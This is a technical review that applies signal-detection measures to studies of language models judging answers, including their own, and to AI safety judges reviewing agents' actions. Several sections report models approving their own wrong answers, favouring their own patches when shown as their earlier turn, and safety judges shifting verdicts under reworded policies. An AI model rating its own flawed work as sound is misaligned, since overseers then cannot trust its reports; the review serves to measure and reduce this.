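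Other experiments in the paper make this plausible. When a model answered a question wrongly and then solved it again without seeing its first answer, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. In a stricter check on 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was right 8.3% of the time. When the researchers used re-solving to verify answers, it approved 92–98% of right answers and 83–95% of wrong ones, depending on the dataset.

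### Five rounds of feedback

False approvals matter more when a model uses its verdicts to decide whether to revise. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which each model answered, judged its answer and received the verdict as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the model, and only 1.5–5.9% had been corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

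A procedure called MirageCheck then replaced the plain verdict. It produces a rival answer, identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the two, and has the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. If the detail doesn't support the original answer, the procedure withdraws approval. For single verdicts, MirageCheck cut the average F from 73% to 40%, but H also fell, from 84% to 62%. Most of the change was in strictness, since c moved from −0.80 to about zero while d′ rose only from 0.38 to 0.57.

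In the five-round loop, the share of initially wrong answers that received a false approval fell from 88% to 43%. Accuracy finished at 41.3%, almost where it had started. MirageCheck prevented the decline in accuracy, but the models rarely had better answers to replace the ones they now rejected.

### Choosing between two answers

Many studies of self-preference show a judge two answers, one of them its own, and ask which is better. The same measures apply if choosing its own answer counts as "yes". Choosing it when it is better is a hit, and choosing it when it is worse is a false alarm.

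Pairwise choice has a neutral point, which a verdict on a single answer lacks. A judge that treats both authors alike should wrongly choose its own answer as often as it wrongly chooses the other one. Then F equals 1 − H and c is zero. The task is also easier than judging one answer, because the judge can use the evidence for both. If single answers have a sensitivity of d′, the difference in evidence between two answers averages d′ when the judge's own is better and −d′ when it is worse, with a standard deviation of √2. This gives

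z(H) − z(F) = 2d′/√2 = √2 × d′

so sensitivity in pairwise choice should be divided by √2 before comparing it with sensitivity for single answers.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, applied this design to maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without labels and in both orders. The researchers looked at pairs with one right answer and one wrong one.

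Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and usually with good reason. But when a strong model's own answer was the wrong one, the model still tended to choose it. The rate of such choices, called "harmful self-preference propensity" in the paper, is the same quantity as F. For the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, it was 86% on maths and 73% on the multiple-choice questions.

Their measure of "legitimate" self-preference is the share of a judge's choices of its own answer that are correct, not the hit rate, so it depends on how often the judge's answer is the better one. Qwen2.5-72B scored about 97% on maths, but a judge with no discrimination that always chose its own answer would also score 97% if that answer was better in 97% of the pairs.

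The reported accuracies still put a bound on the hit rate. Accuracy is a weighted average of H and 1 − F, the rate at which the judge correctly chooses the other model's answer, so if one of these is below the average, the other must be above it. Against GPT-4o on maths, Qwen2.5-72B had an F of 53% and was right in 76% of pairs, so its H was at least 76%. It could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some degree (z(H) − z(F) of at least 0.64), but it was biased toward its own (c of −0.40 or lower). Against the much weaker Mistral-7B, it had an F of 100% and an accuracy of 98.8%, so it chose its own answer almost regardless of which answer was right.

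(The paper's figures seem to mix two procedures. Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer over GPT-4o's on 1.2% of 500 maths problems, which is six choices, but its reported F of 36.3% would take at least 29. The first figure allows the judge to declare a tie, and the second apparently doesn't.)

The average F of 86% gives every opponent equal weight, although Mistral-7B can have beaten Qwen2.5-72B on only very few problems. F also varied widely by opponent on the multiple-choice questions, where the same judge had an F of 100% against Llama-3.2-1B and 21% against GPT-4o. A weak model may choose the right letter but explain it poorly, and a judge that prefers a well-argued wrong answer in that case is making a different mistake from favouring itself.

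Judges made harmful choices less often when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. On maths, F fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B. Either better discrimination or a stricter criterion for choosing their own answers would explain this.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A model's harmful choices all come from questions it got wrong, and a model that can't answer a question will probably struggle to judge answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer had lost to a better one, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the better one. The judge then chose again. If the judge chose the losing answer more often when it was its own, the difference counted as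 self-preference.

They measured this with the probability the judge gave each vote. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own losing answers an average probability of 62.0% and the substitutes 42.7%, which leaves 19.3 points of self-preference. They repeated the comparison across 16 models and nine datasets and concluded that poor evaluation of hard items accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

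The 89.6% reduction compares the extra preference with the judge's whole tendency to choose losing answers, as if a judge with no self-preference would never make a mistake. Such a judge would still make some, so a large part of the original figure was bound to disappear. The 89.6% also matches a simple average of the reductions in the paper's main results, excluding news summaries. That average counts a judge that preferred the substitute as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping the reductions at 100% gives about 85%.

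The average also hides large differences between models.

| Judge and task | Own losing answer | Substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, programming | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, maths | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 |
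| Llama-3.2-3B, multiple choice | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |

If we treat these averages as false-alarm rates, the rise from 42.7% to 62.0% for Qwen2.5-72B on multiple choice is about half a z unit, which is as large as the shift in the table at the start of this section. The same model's maths result is based on only 20 problems that it got wrong.

The control also can't separate criterion from sensitivity. It uses only pairs in which the judge's answer is worse, so it compares one false-alarm rate (F) with another. Repeating the swap for pairs in which the judge's answer is better would supply the hit rates. If the judge also chose its own better answers more readily than equally successful substitutes, a criterion shift would be the natural explanation.

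Two answers that lose to the same opponent may not be equally convincing, because the substitute's mistake may be cruder or subtler than the one in the model's own answer. This matters most in a retest of a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which had linked models' preference for their own news summaries to their ability to recognise them. With the control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the substitute summaries to their own by 18 to 23 points. But the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better.

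An appendix reports a fairer comparison for maths, programming and multiple choice, in which the substitute had to reach the same wrong answer as the judge. This largely removes the effect of selection. Averaged over the three tasks, the preference remained positive for three of the larger models, at 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. It was zero or slightly negative for the other eight. These three models therefore seem to prefer their own version of a mistake, perhaps because the wording or reasoning is familiar.

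Roytburg and colleagues also revisited written reasoning and found its benefits inconsistent. On maths, the self-preference left after the control was larger with reasoning than without it for Qwen2.5-7B (18.9 points against 9.4) but smaller for Qwen2.5-32B (8.3 against 12.4). On multiple choice, the original measure was higher with reasoning for four of five models, but the self-preference left after the control was lower for all five. The number of wrong answers was very different with reasoning than without it, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

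### Grading against a list of requirements

With a rubric, a judge gives a yes/no verdict on each requirement, such as whether a text avoids commas, instead of choosing between two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses two benchmarks, one for following instructions and one for code, on which a program can check each requirement. It divides each judge's false-alarm rate on its own outputs by its average false-alarm rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge treats both alike.

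On the instruction benchmark, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were clearly above it. The code benchmark produced larger ratios, including 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

A ratio can easily reach 20 when the baseline rate is small, so it need not mean overwhelming favouritism. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% correct, so it can't have approved much failing code by other models. A rise from 1% to 20% would be 1.5 z units, which is large but no larger than the difference in z(F) between Gemma's own trivia errors and GPT-4o's easy foils. The ratio allows for a judge's general leniency, but not for how subtle each author's mistakes are. Code by GPT-5 that fails a test probably fails for a subtler reason than code by a 4-billion-parameter model, and Pandit and colleagues found that stronger models' errors were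 harder to catch. The ratios also come without the corresponding hit rates.

The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with requirements written by people. They had no program to check whether answers met these requirements, so they treated the majority verdict of five judges as correct. GPT-5 again favoured itself, with a ratio of 1.54, and overestimated its overall score by about 4 points. The two Llama 4 models had ratios of 0.80 and 0.71, so they gave undeserved credit to their own answers less often than to other models' answers. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the five reference judges, which would tend to reduce its apparent false alarms.

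Self-preference on the instruction benchmark was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they checked requirements. A judge may recognise its own output more easily when it is shown next to another model's. Results from pairwise comparisons may therefore not apply to a model that checks one answer at a time.

### Models that under-rate themselves

For essays, summaries and advice, there may be no right answer to check against. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead. Nine models each responded to 596 prompts, and people scored the 5,364 responses for qualities such as completeness and correctness. The same nine models then scored them too. Leaving out the terms for the quality being scored and for models of the same family, the researchers' equation is

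judge's score = general leniency + β × human score + γ × (1 if the response is the judge's own, otherwise 0)

β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is the bonus for its own work. With a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.25, a judge with no general leniency would give another model's response 0.40 and its own 0.65 when people scored both at 0.50. Comparing average scores without the human ones would confuse this bonus with real differences in quality.

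Self-preference evidently varies between language models. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than human scores would predict. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower than predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families, so using a judge from the same family as the model being graded can also bias the scores.

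γ resembles a criterion shift, and β plays something like the part of sensitivity. But each judge has only one β, which applies to its own responses and to everyone else's. The equation therefore assumes that a judge follows quality equally well in both, and can't detect weaker discrimination on its own work. A second slope for the judge's own responses would test that assumption.

Some of the bonus may also be quality that the human raters missed. The three raters often gave the same score, but their agreement was only modest after correcting for chance. When the human scores are noisy, the regression corrects for only part of the true difference between authors, and the rest ends up in γ. Strong models would then seem to over-rate themselves and weak ones to under-rate themselves, which is roughly the pattern for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. The equation has no term, like the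 one Jin and colleagues used, for how highly judges in general score each author. Adding one would show whether GPT-4o rates its own responses more highly than the other eight judges do.

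## Changing the prompt while the outputs stay the same

Outputs from two authors differ in more than authorship. Giving a judge the same outputs twice and changing only the prompt keeps quality and grading difficulty constant, so any change in H or F beyond chance has to come from the judge.

Reusing the same outputs also makes the estimated difference between prompts more precise. Suppose a judge approves 50 of 100 bad outputs under a neutral prompt and 40 of 100 under a strict one. If each prompt was tested on a different 100 outputs, the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 7 points. If both were tested on the same 100, and the strict prompt changed ten approvals to rejections and no other verdicts, the standard error is 3 points.

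If the model rejects an output under the original prompt but approves it under a stricter one, the cause is either noise or a change in how the model ranks the outputs, because a higher threshold alone can't turn a rejection into an approval.

Running the same prompt again shows how noisy a judge is. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) did this with five judges that decided from records of AI agents' actions whether each agent had followed a written safety policy. Even at temperature zero, the verdicts differed in 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of identical runs, depending on the judge.

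They then reworded the policy in ways that three annotators agreed had kept its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts 9.1 percentage points more often than a rerun did. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often than on a rerun. A strict prompt and a neutral prompt always differ in wording as well as strictness, and wording alone can change some judges' verdicts, so using several versions of each prompt would be safer than using one.

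Even with fixed outputs, a lower threshold looks the same as more evidence for every output. A new prompt may also change what counts as a good output, and then the old answer key no longer applies.

### Asking the judge to be strict

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers and let them choose one or declare a tie. Under the neutral prompt, judges were to choose the better answer, or declare a tie if the two were about equally good. Under the strict prompt, they could choose an answer only if it had a "material quality advantage", and were to declare a tie when the evidence was insufficient.

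The main experiment used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer to each task as better than the others. The two answers in each pair were similar in length, and each judge saw them in both orders. The judges graded the benchmark's answers, so the experiment did not test self-evaluation.

The strict prompt lowered the share of correct choices from 82.4% to 58.8% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 87.3% to 79.4% for Qwen3.6-35B.

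| Judge | Prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

(Each row covers 204 comparisons. One reply from Qwen2.5 under the strict prompt was unusable.)

A simple model can separate strictness from discrimination here. Suppose the evidence in favour of the better answer has mean m and standard deviation 1, and the judge chooses an answer only if the evidence favours it by more than k. Then z(correct) = m − k and z(wrong) = −(m + k), which gives

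m = ½[z(correct) − z(wrong)]

k = −½[z(correct) + z(wrong)]

k is calculated like c, with correct choices as hits and wrong choices as false alarms. For Qwen2.5, k rises from 0.01 to 0.60 and m falls only from 0.94 to 0.82. The standard error of each m is about 0.1, so this looks like a change in strictness with little or no loss of discrimination.

For Qwen3.6, by contrast, k rose only from 0.04 to 0.14, while m fell from 1.18 to 0.96. The model also made more wrong choices under the strict prompt. A higher k alone cannot cause that, because raising k only turns choices into ties. Cacioli's strict prompt similarly lowered sensitivity while barely moving the criterion. But Qwen3.6 made only five more wrong choices, so the difference could be due to chance.

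Even for Qwen2.5, one threshold doesn't describe the change well. With the answers in one order, its share of correct choices fell from 87.3% to 46.1%, but in the other order it fell only from 77.5% to 71.6%. These drops are 1.24 and 0.18 z units, whereas a single higher threshold would have produced equal drops. The strict prompt may have made the judge much more reluctant to choose an answer in one of the two positions. Usami and colleagues caution that the sequence of requests or a change in the server could also have contributed.

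### Why two prompts cannot prove that discrimination is unchanged

The same experiment included pairs of identical answers. Usami and colleagues call a preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the signal a light detector gives in the dark. Neither judge showed any such preference in 102 trials under either prompt.

The trials with identical answers can't show whether d′ changed, because the false-alarm rate F was already zero under the neutral prompt and the strict prompt could not lower it. If we counted correct choices as hits and preferences between identical answers as false alarms, and applied the usual correction for rates of zero, d′ for Qwen2.5 would fall by about 0.7. This fall would appear even if the judge had only become stricter, because the correction gives the same F for both prompts. Identical answers are also unusually easy to recognise as a tie, so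 these trials are weak evidence of how the judge treats different answers of equal quality.

Usami and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. A strict prompt can reduce false preferences by raising the threshold, by making the judge worse at telling answers apart, or both. To show that discrimination stayed the same, a researcher would have to decide in advance how small a change must be to count as none, then show that the actual change is smaller.

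Their smaller, exploratory experiment with Qwen2.5-32B used answers that met some of five requirements. When two differently worded answers met the same requirements, the judge preferred one of them in 31 of 120 comparisons under the neutral prompt and in none under the strict prompt. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge's share of correct choices fell from 94% under the neutral prompt to 50% under the strict prompt.

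In the model above, the neutral results give k = 1.13 and m = 2.69. If m stayed at 2.69 and k rose enough to bring correct choices down to 50%, the judge would be expected to make about 0.9 false preferences in 120 comparisons. It made none, which fits a change in strictness alone. But if m had fallen to 2.3, the expected number would be 2.6, and the judge would make none about 8% of the time. The result therefore doesn't rule out a moderate loss of discrimination.

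The same strict prompt had little effect on other judges. On the same 102 tasks, correct choices fell from 90.7% to 89.7% for Qwen3.8-flash-next and from 89.2% to 86.8% for gpt-oss-120b. The effect can also vary between kinds of task. Usami and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B on 485 further tasks, where it lost 63 of its 836 correct choices under the strict prompt. Just over half of those losses were on tasks about following precise instructions, which made up only 16% of the comparisons. A developer who wants a stricter judge has to measure how a strict prompt affects that judge on the intended task.

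### Giving the judge detailed instructions

A prompt can also make a judge stricter without asking it to be strict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to very hard academic questions. The judges also saw the reference answer. Some prompts gave only a brief instruction, while the longest added grading principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

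Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that "leniency" fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy hardly changed. They define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false approvals. Unlike c, this share depends on how many of the answers are right. A judge with H = 90% and F = 10% has a criterion of zero, but on 800 wrong answers and 200 right ones it makes 80 false approvals and 20 false rejections, for a leniency of 80%. On 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones, the same judge's leniency would be 20%.

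That problem matters less when every prompt is used to grade the same 600 answers. Multiplying leniency by the number of errors lets us recover how many mistakes of each kind there were among each prompt's 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | False approvals | False rejections | Leniency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | 96.6% |
| Medium | 283 | 103 | 73.3% | 96.8% |
| Longest | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | 96.0% |

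The longest prompt prevented 81 false approvals and caused 150 extra false rejections. If half the answers were right, c rose from −0.32 to −0.02 and d′ fell from 3.83 to 3.51. The changes are about the same size if 30% or 70% of the answers were right.

However, the fall in d′ may come from the way Vaugrante and Hagendorff labeled the answers. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting agreed on an answer, they took the majority verdict as correct. This rule labeled 553 of the 600 answers, including 429 on which all the combinations agreed, so no judge could be marked wrong. On the other 124, an "error" is a verdict that differs from the majority's. If the longest prompt led several judges to notice a real flaw that most of the others missed, their verdicts would count as false rejections.

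People decided the labels for the remaining 47 answers. On these, the longest prompt reduced errors from 359 to 316, pooled over ten models. The number of wrong answers among the 47 isn't reported, but 35 would fit the error counts. If there were 35, c rose from −0.23 to +0.05 while d′ barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.80. The set is small and unusually contentious, but the criterion moved about as much as in the full set, and most of the loss of sensitivity disappeared when people, not the judges, supplied the labels.

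The longest prompt also changed the standard for approval. Judges had to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and reject a response with one critical error even if its final answer looked plausible. A judge that followed these instructions would reject some responses that a judge with the short prompt should approve, so a single answer key can't be right for both. Some of the extra rejections may therefore come from following the new instructions rather than from a higher threshold for the old question.

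Most of the verdicts that changed moved in the direction expected from a higher threshold. Compared with the shortest prompt, the longest turned 2.5% of verdicts from approval to rejection and 0.6% from rejection to approval. Changing how much the judges reasoned altered 2.0% of verdicts without making the judges reliably more or less lenient, so noise could account for the 0.6%.

### Giving the judge a more lenient policy

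Weng and colleagues deliberately changed the standard by writing a strict and a lenient version of a safety policy that covered the same risks. The strict version prohibited actions that the lenient one discouraged, and any violation counted under it, while only clear and significant violations counted under the lenient one. Each judge applied both versions to 200 records from ASSEBench, a benchmark of agents' actions.

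| Judge | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 141 | 0 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 122 | 1 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 118 | 0 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 0 | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 0 | 32.0% |

If "safe" counts as approval, 515 of the 516 changes were toward approval. This is strong evidence of greater leniency, but it doesn't show how d′ changed. Suppose a judge approves 40 of 100 acceptable records and 10 of 100 unacceptable ones under the strict policy, for a d′ of 1.03. The lenient policy adds 60 approvals and removes none. d′ rises to 1.71 if 45 of the new approvals are for acceptable records, but falls to 0.78 if only 30 are. Weng and colleagues count how often verdicts changed, but not how many of the changes were correct.

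Some verdicts should change with the policy, because ASSEBench has separate human labels for strict and lenient readings, and the two disagreed for half of the records in the researchers' main sample. If the 200 records had the same balance, a judge that always matched the human labels would change about half of its verdicts. DeepSeek changed more than half, and Claude Haiku changed fewer. Scoring each verdict against the label for the policy the judge was given would produce a separate H and F for each policy, which would show whether sensitivity changed as well.

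### Telling the judge how many to expect

Stating a base rate is a cleaner way to move the criterion because it justifies a lower threshold without changing the standard or adding information about any particular output. Researchers studying belief bias used the same method with people.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this method on six open-weight models, both before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. The same measures apply if "AI" counts as yes, although the models were not grading their own outputs. A sentence in the prompt stated that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-generated.

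For each text, Laubrock measured the model's log-odds of answering "AI" rather than "human". Laubrock then calculated sensitivity (d′) from the area under the resulting ROC curve, and response bias (c) by cutting the log-odds at zero. Sensitivity could therefore be measured even for a model that gave every text the same answer.

Many of the models' answers varied too little for the criterion, c, to move much. In 14 comparisons between the 20% and 80% prompts, the answers varied enough under both prompts for c to move freely. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, while d′ changed reliably in only three. The average change in d′ across the 14 was 0.10.

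The criterion moved in 48 of the 72 comparisons, always toward "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either base rate. Sensitivity (d′) changed reliably in 28 comparisons, 25 of them among the 58 outside the favourable group. The changes in d′ were small, averaging 0.14 over all 72 comparisons, and had no consistent direction. The stated base rate therefore mainly affected the criterion, but it also changed d′ slightly.

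The models' log-odds suggest why. Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% lowers the optimal ln β by ln 16, or 2.77. An ideal judge would raise its log-odds of "AI" by that amount for every text, leaving their order and the ROC curve unchanged.

Before assistant training, the models raised their log-odds by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but by nearly the same amount for every text. After it, five of the six raised them too much, by 3.67 to 10.93 on average. The rise also varied much more from text to text, which can change d′ by changing which texts the models rate as most like AI writing.

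Exact wording also mattered, so a criterion measured with one prompt reflects both the model and that prompt. After assistant training, Gemma 3 4B raised its log-odds by 10.65 when the sentence gave the share of AI texts first and by 5.61 when it gave the share of human texts first. Swapping the order of "human" and "AI" in the question moved c by 0.78 on average, about two thirds as much as changing the base rate from 20% to 80% did.

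These results may not carry over directly to self-evaluation. Most of the models were poor at the authorship task, and some tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A more direct test would be to have a model grade the same set of its own answers twice, telling it once that 20% of them were right and once that 80% were.

### Showing the judge its own earlier turn

Changing the apparent author is the manipulation that tests self-preference most directly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) did this through the structure of the conversation. Models wrote patches (code changes) for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, then rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale. Each project's own tests showed which patches worked.

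In the baseline condition, the patch appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the "previous turn" condition, it appeared as something the model had already written, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one reply.

| Where the patch appeared | AUC | d_a |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 0.99 | 3.3 |
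| Model's previous turn | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 1.7 |

The d_a values follow from the AUCs if the evidence is normally distributed. The model gave higher ratings when the patch was presented as its own work, and wrong patches gained more than right ones. Sensitivity fell, so the change isn't purely a criterion shift.

The previous-turn result is more secure than the same-turn result, because Khullar and colleagues describe the same-turn patches inconsistently. In one place they say the model newly wrote the patches in the same reply as the ratings. In another they say the patches came from a model that had not been asked for a rating. If the patches were new, the outputs were not fixed, and differences between the patches could explain part of the fall to 0.89.

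The ten-point scale also complicates the interpretation, because a wrong patch rated 6 can move up but a right patch already rated 10 can't. Suppose the underlying evidence still had an AUC of 0.99, but the model had become so generous that it gave the top rating to 99% of right patches and 16% of wrong ones. The ties alone would lower the AUC to about 0.92. A developer couldn't separate the tied patches by raising the threshold, so the ratings would be less useful in practice, even though the model might be no worse at recognising bad code. The log-odds of a yes/no verdict, or the number of patches with the top rating in each condition, would help show whether the model had become worse at recognising bad code or the AUC had fallen because of ties.

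The effect seems to occur only when the model really wrote the patch. When a model rated another model's patch as if it had written it in its previous turn, the AUC stayed at 0.99. But the paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. According to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, while the main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater throughout. If the caption is right, different models rated their own patches and another model's, and Claude might simply be less susceptible to the effect.

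Khullar and colleagues had several models rate their own and one another's patches, and measured how much each rating rose when the patch moved from the user's message to the rater's previous turn. Ratings rose most when the rater had written the patch itself. The layout of the conversation would affect every patch alike, so it can't be the whole explanation. Models apparently recognise something in their own code, or find it easier to accept as their own.

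Telling the rater who wrote the patch had much less effect. With the patch in the user's message, Khullar and colleagues told the rater that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't name an author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these conditions. This test used ratings of security risk, and all the patches were insecure, so it can't measure d′. The result makes it less likely that the words "Your answer" explain much of Gemma's leniency toward its own trivia answers, although Gemma's task was very different.

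Turn position can't explain every case of self-preference either. In the medical-image experiments by Jin and colleagues, the models judged each answer in a fresh conversation and still approved their own more often. Khullar and colleagues found a separate problem with asking a model for a rating in the conversation where it did the work.

Developers can easily miss that problem because they often test a judge on a fixed set of outputs from other sources, where its AUC would be 0.99 in either position, and then use it to check its own work. A threshold chosen on the fixed set would let through more bad patches than expected, and raising the threshold later would reject more good ones. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the output into a new conversation before asking for the rating.

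## What the model represents and what it answers

A model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer, could contain good evidence about its errors that doesn't affect its verdicts. Hit and false-alarm rates are calculated from the verdicts, so they can't reveal this evidence, and researchers look for it in the activations instead. If it is there, it may be possible to raise a low d′ without a more capable model.

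### Probes, steering and patching

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a list of numbers for each one. In Gemma 3 27B, each list has 5,376 numbers, and each of the model's 62 layers updates them in turn. A token's numbers can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, and the model computes its answer from the last token's list.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations for one token at one layer. Researchers choose the weights that best predict some target, such as whether an answer is right, and test the probe on new examples. The probe gives every output a score, so it has an ROC curve, an AUC and a d′, as a judge's ratings do. If a probe for correctness has a much higher d′ than the model's verdicts, the activations contain evidence that the verdicts don't reflect.

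A probe can't show that the model uses the information, because the researchers chose the probe's weights. Steering and activation patching test this by changing the model's activations as it runs. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations, for instance to push the model toward answering Yes. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another at a chosen layer and token. If patching changes the verdict, the copied activations contain something that can affect it.

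### Predicting Gemma's verdict before the request to check

Gemma's verdicts on its own trivia answers were largely predictable before it was asked for them. Kumaran and colleagues probed the model at the line break after each answer, when it had read the question and its answer but not the request to check that answer. The probe predicted Gemma's later verdict with an AUC of 0.986 over all answers and 0.958 among wrong answers alone. Another probe score in the paper is 0.892 for wrong answers.

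The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations hold more information about accuracy than its stated confidence does. Their result can't establish this, because the probe's target was Gemma's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer was correct. A probe that copied every verdict would have a perfect AUC for this target, but it would approve the same two thirds of Gemma's errors as the verdicts do and have the same d′ of 1.67. A test for evidence that the verdicts leave out would need a probe that predicts whether the first answer was right, compared with the log-odds of Gemma's own Y or N.

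The patching experiment does measure discrimination. On 1,000 questions, Gemma's verdicts had a d′ of 1.17. The researchers replaced the activations at each answer's tokens with averages, which removed the information about what the answer was, and d′ fell to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at layer 30 for the line break alone, and d′ rose to 0.89. The line break therefore carries enough information to recover about three quarters of the loss.

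Gemma doesn't depend on that one position, though. Erasing the line break's activations and leaving the rest intact changed d′ by at most 0.06. Erasing those at the last token of the answer lowered d′ much more, and at some layers erasing both lowered it further still, so the two positions seem to hold partly the same information. Probes could also predict the verdict from two later positions, but restoring the activations there recovered nothing, which suggests that information can be readable at a position without influencing the answer.

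Kumaran and colleagues also tried to predict which errors Gemma could correct. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed on its second attempt, the probe identified the successful corrections with an AUC of 0.614. A combination of stated confidence and the model's output probabilities did no better than chance. A control that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right, so the activations may add little beyond these text features.

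The probes did better when Gemma judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.86. But many of those answers were to questions that Gemma had already answered correctly. A probe could score well by recognising questions that are easy for Gemma, which is less useful for predicting whether Gemma can repair its own mistakes.

The choice of target also matters in arithmetic problems. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put wrong results into the early steps of such problems. Probes detected whether a model was working from a wrong result, with AUCs above 0.98 in all five model variants, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

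### Good evidence behind a bad threshold

A model's response criterion alone may explain why a probe discriminates much better than the model's verdicts do. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by one change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its verdicts had a d′ of zero, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

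Most of that evidence was also present in the model's output. Its log-odds of YES had an AUC of 0.887, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. But the log-odds were far too high, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and the model answered YES to even the least convincing conclusion. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on some logical structures and applied it to others, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A judge with a d′ of 1.7 and a neutral criterion would be right about 80% of the time, so the new threshold performed about as well as any threshold could.

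Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The criterion shifted a great deal, with the average log-odds moving to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. Sensitivity barely changed, with the AUC rising from 0.880 to 0.893.

The difference between the two AUCs, 0.964 and 0.887, reflects discrimination that even the log-odds didn't capture. This difference shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. A researcher who can see a model's output probabilities should therefore check them before looking for hidden knowledge in its activations.

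*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using a model that read medical cases written by physicians. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts this hit rate from the AUC and describes the result as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. If the evidence curves are normal and equally wide, an AUC of 98.2% corresponds to a d′ of about 3, and a judge that used all of that evidence could still have a hit rate of 45% if it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless cases. The real gap depends on the model's false-alarm rate.

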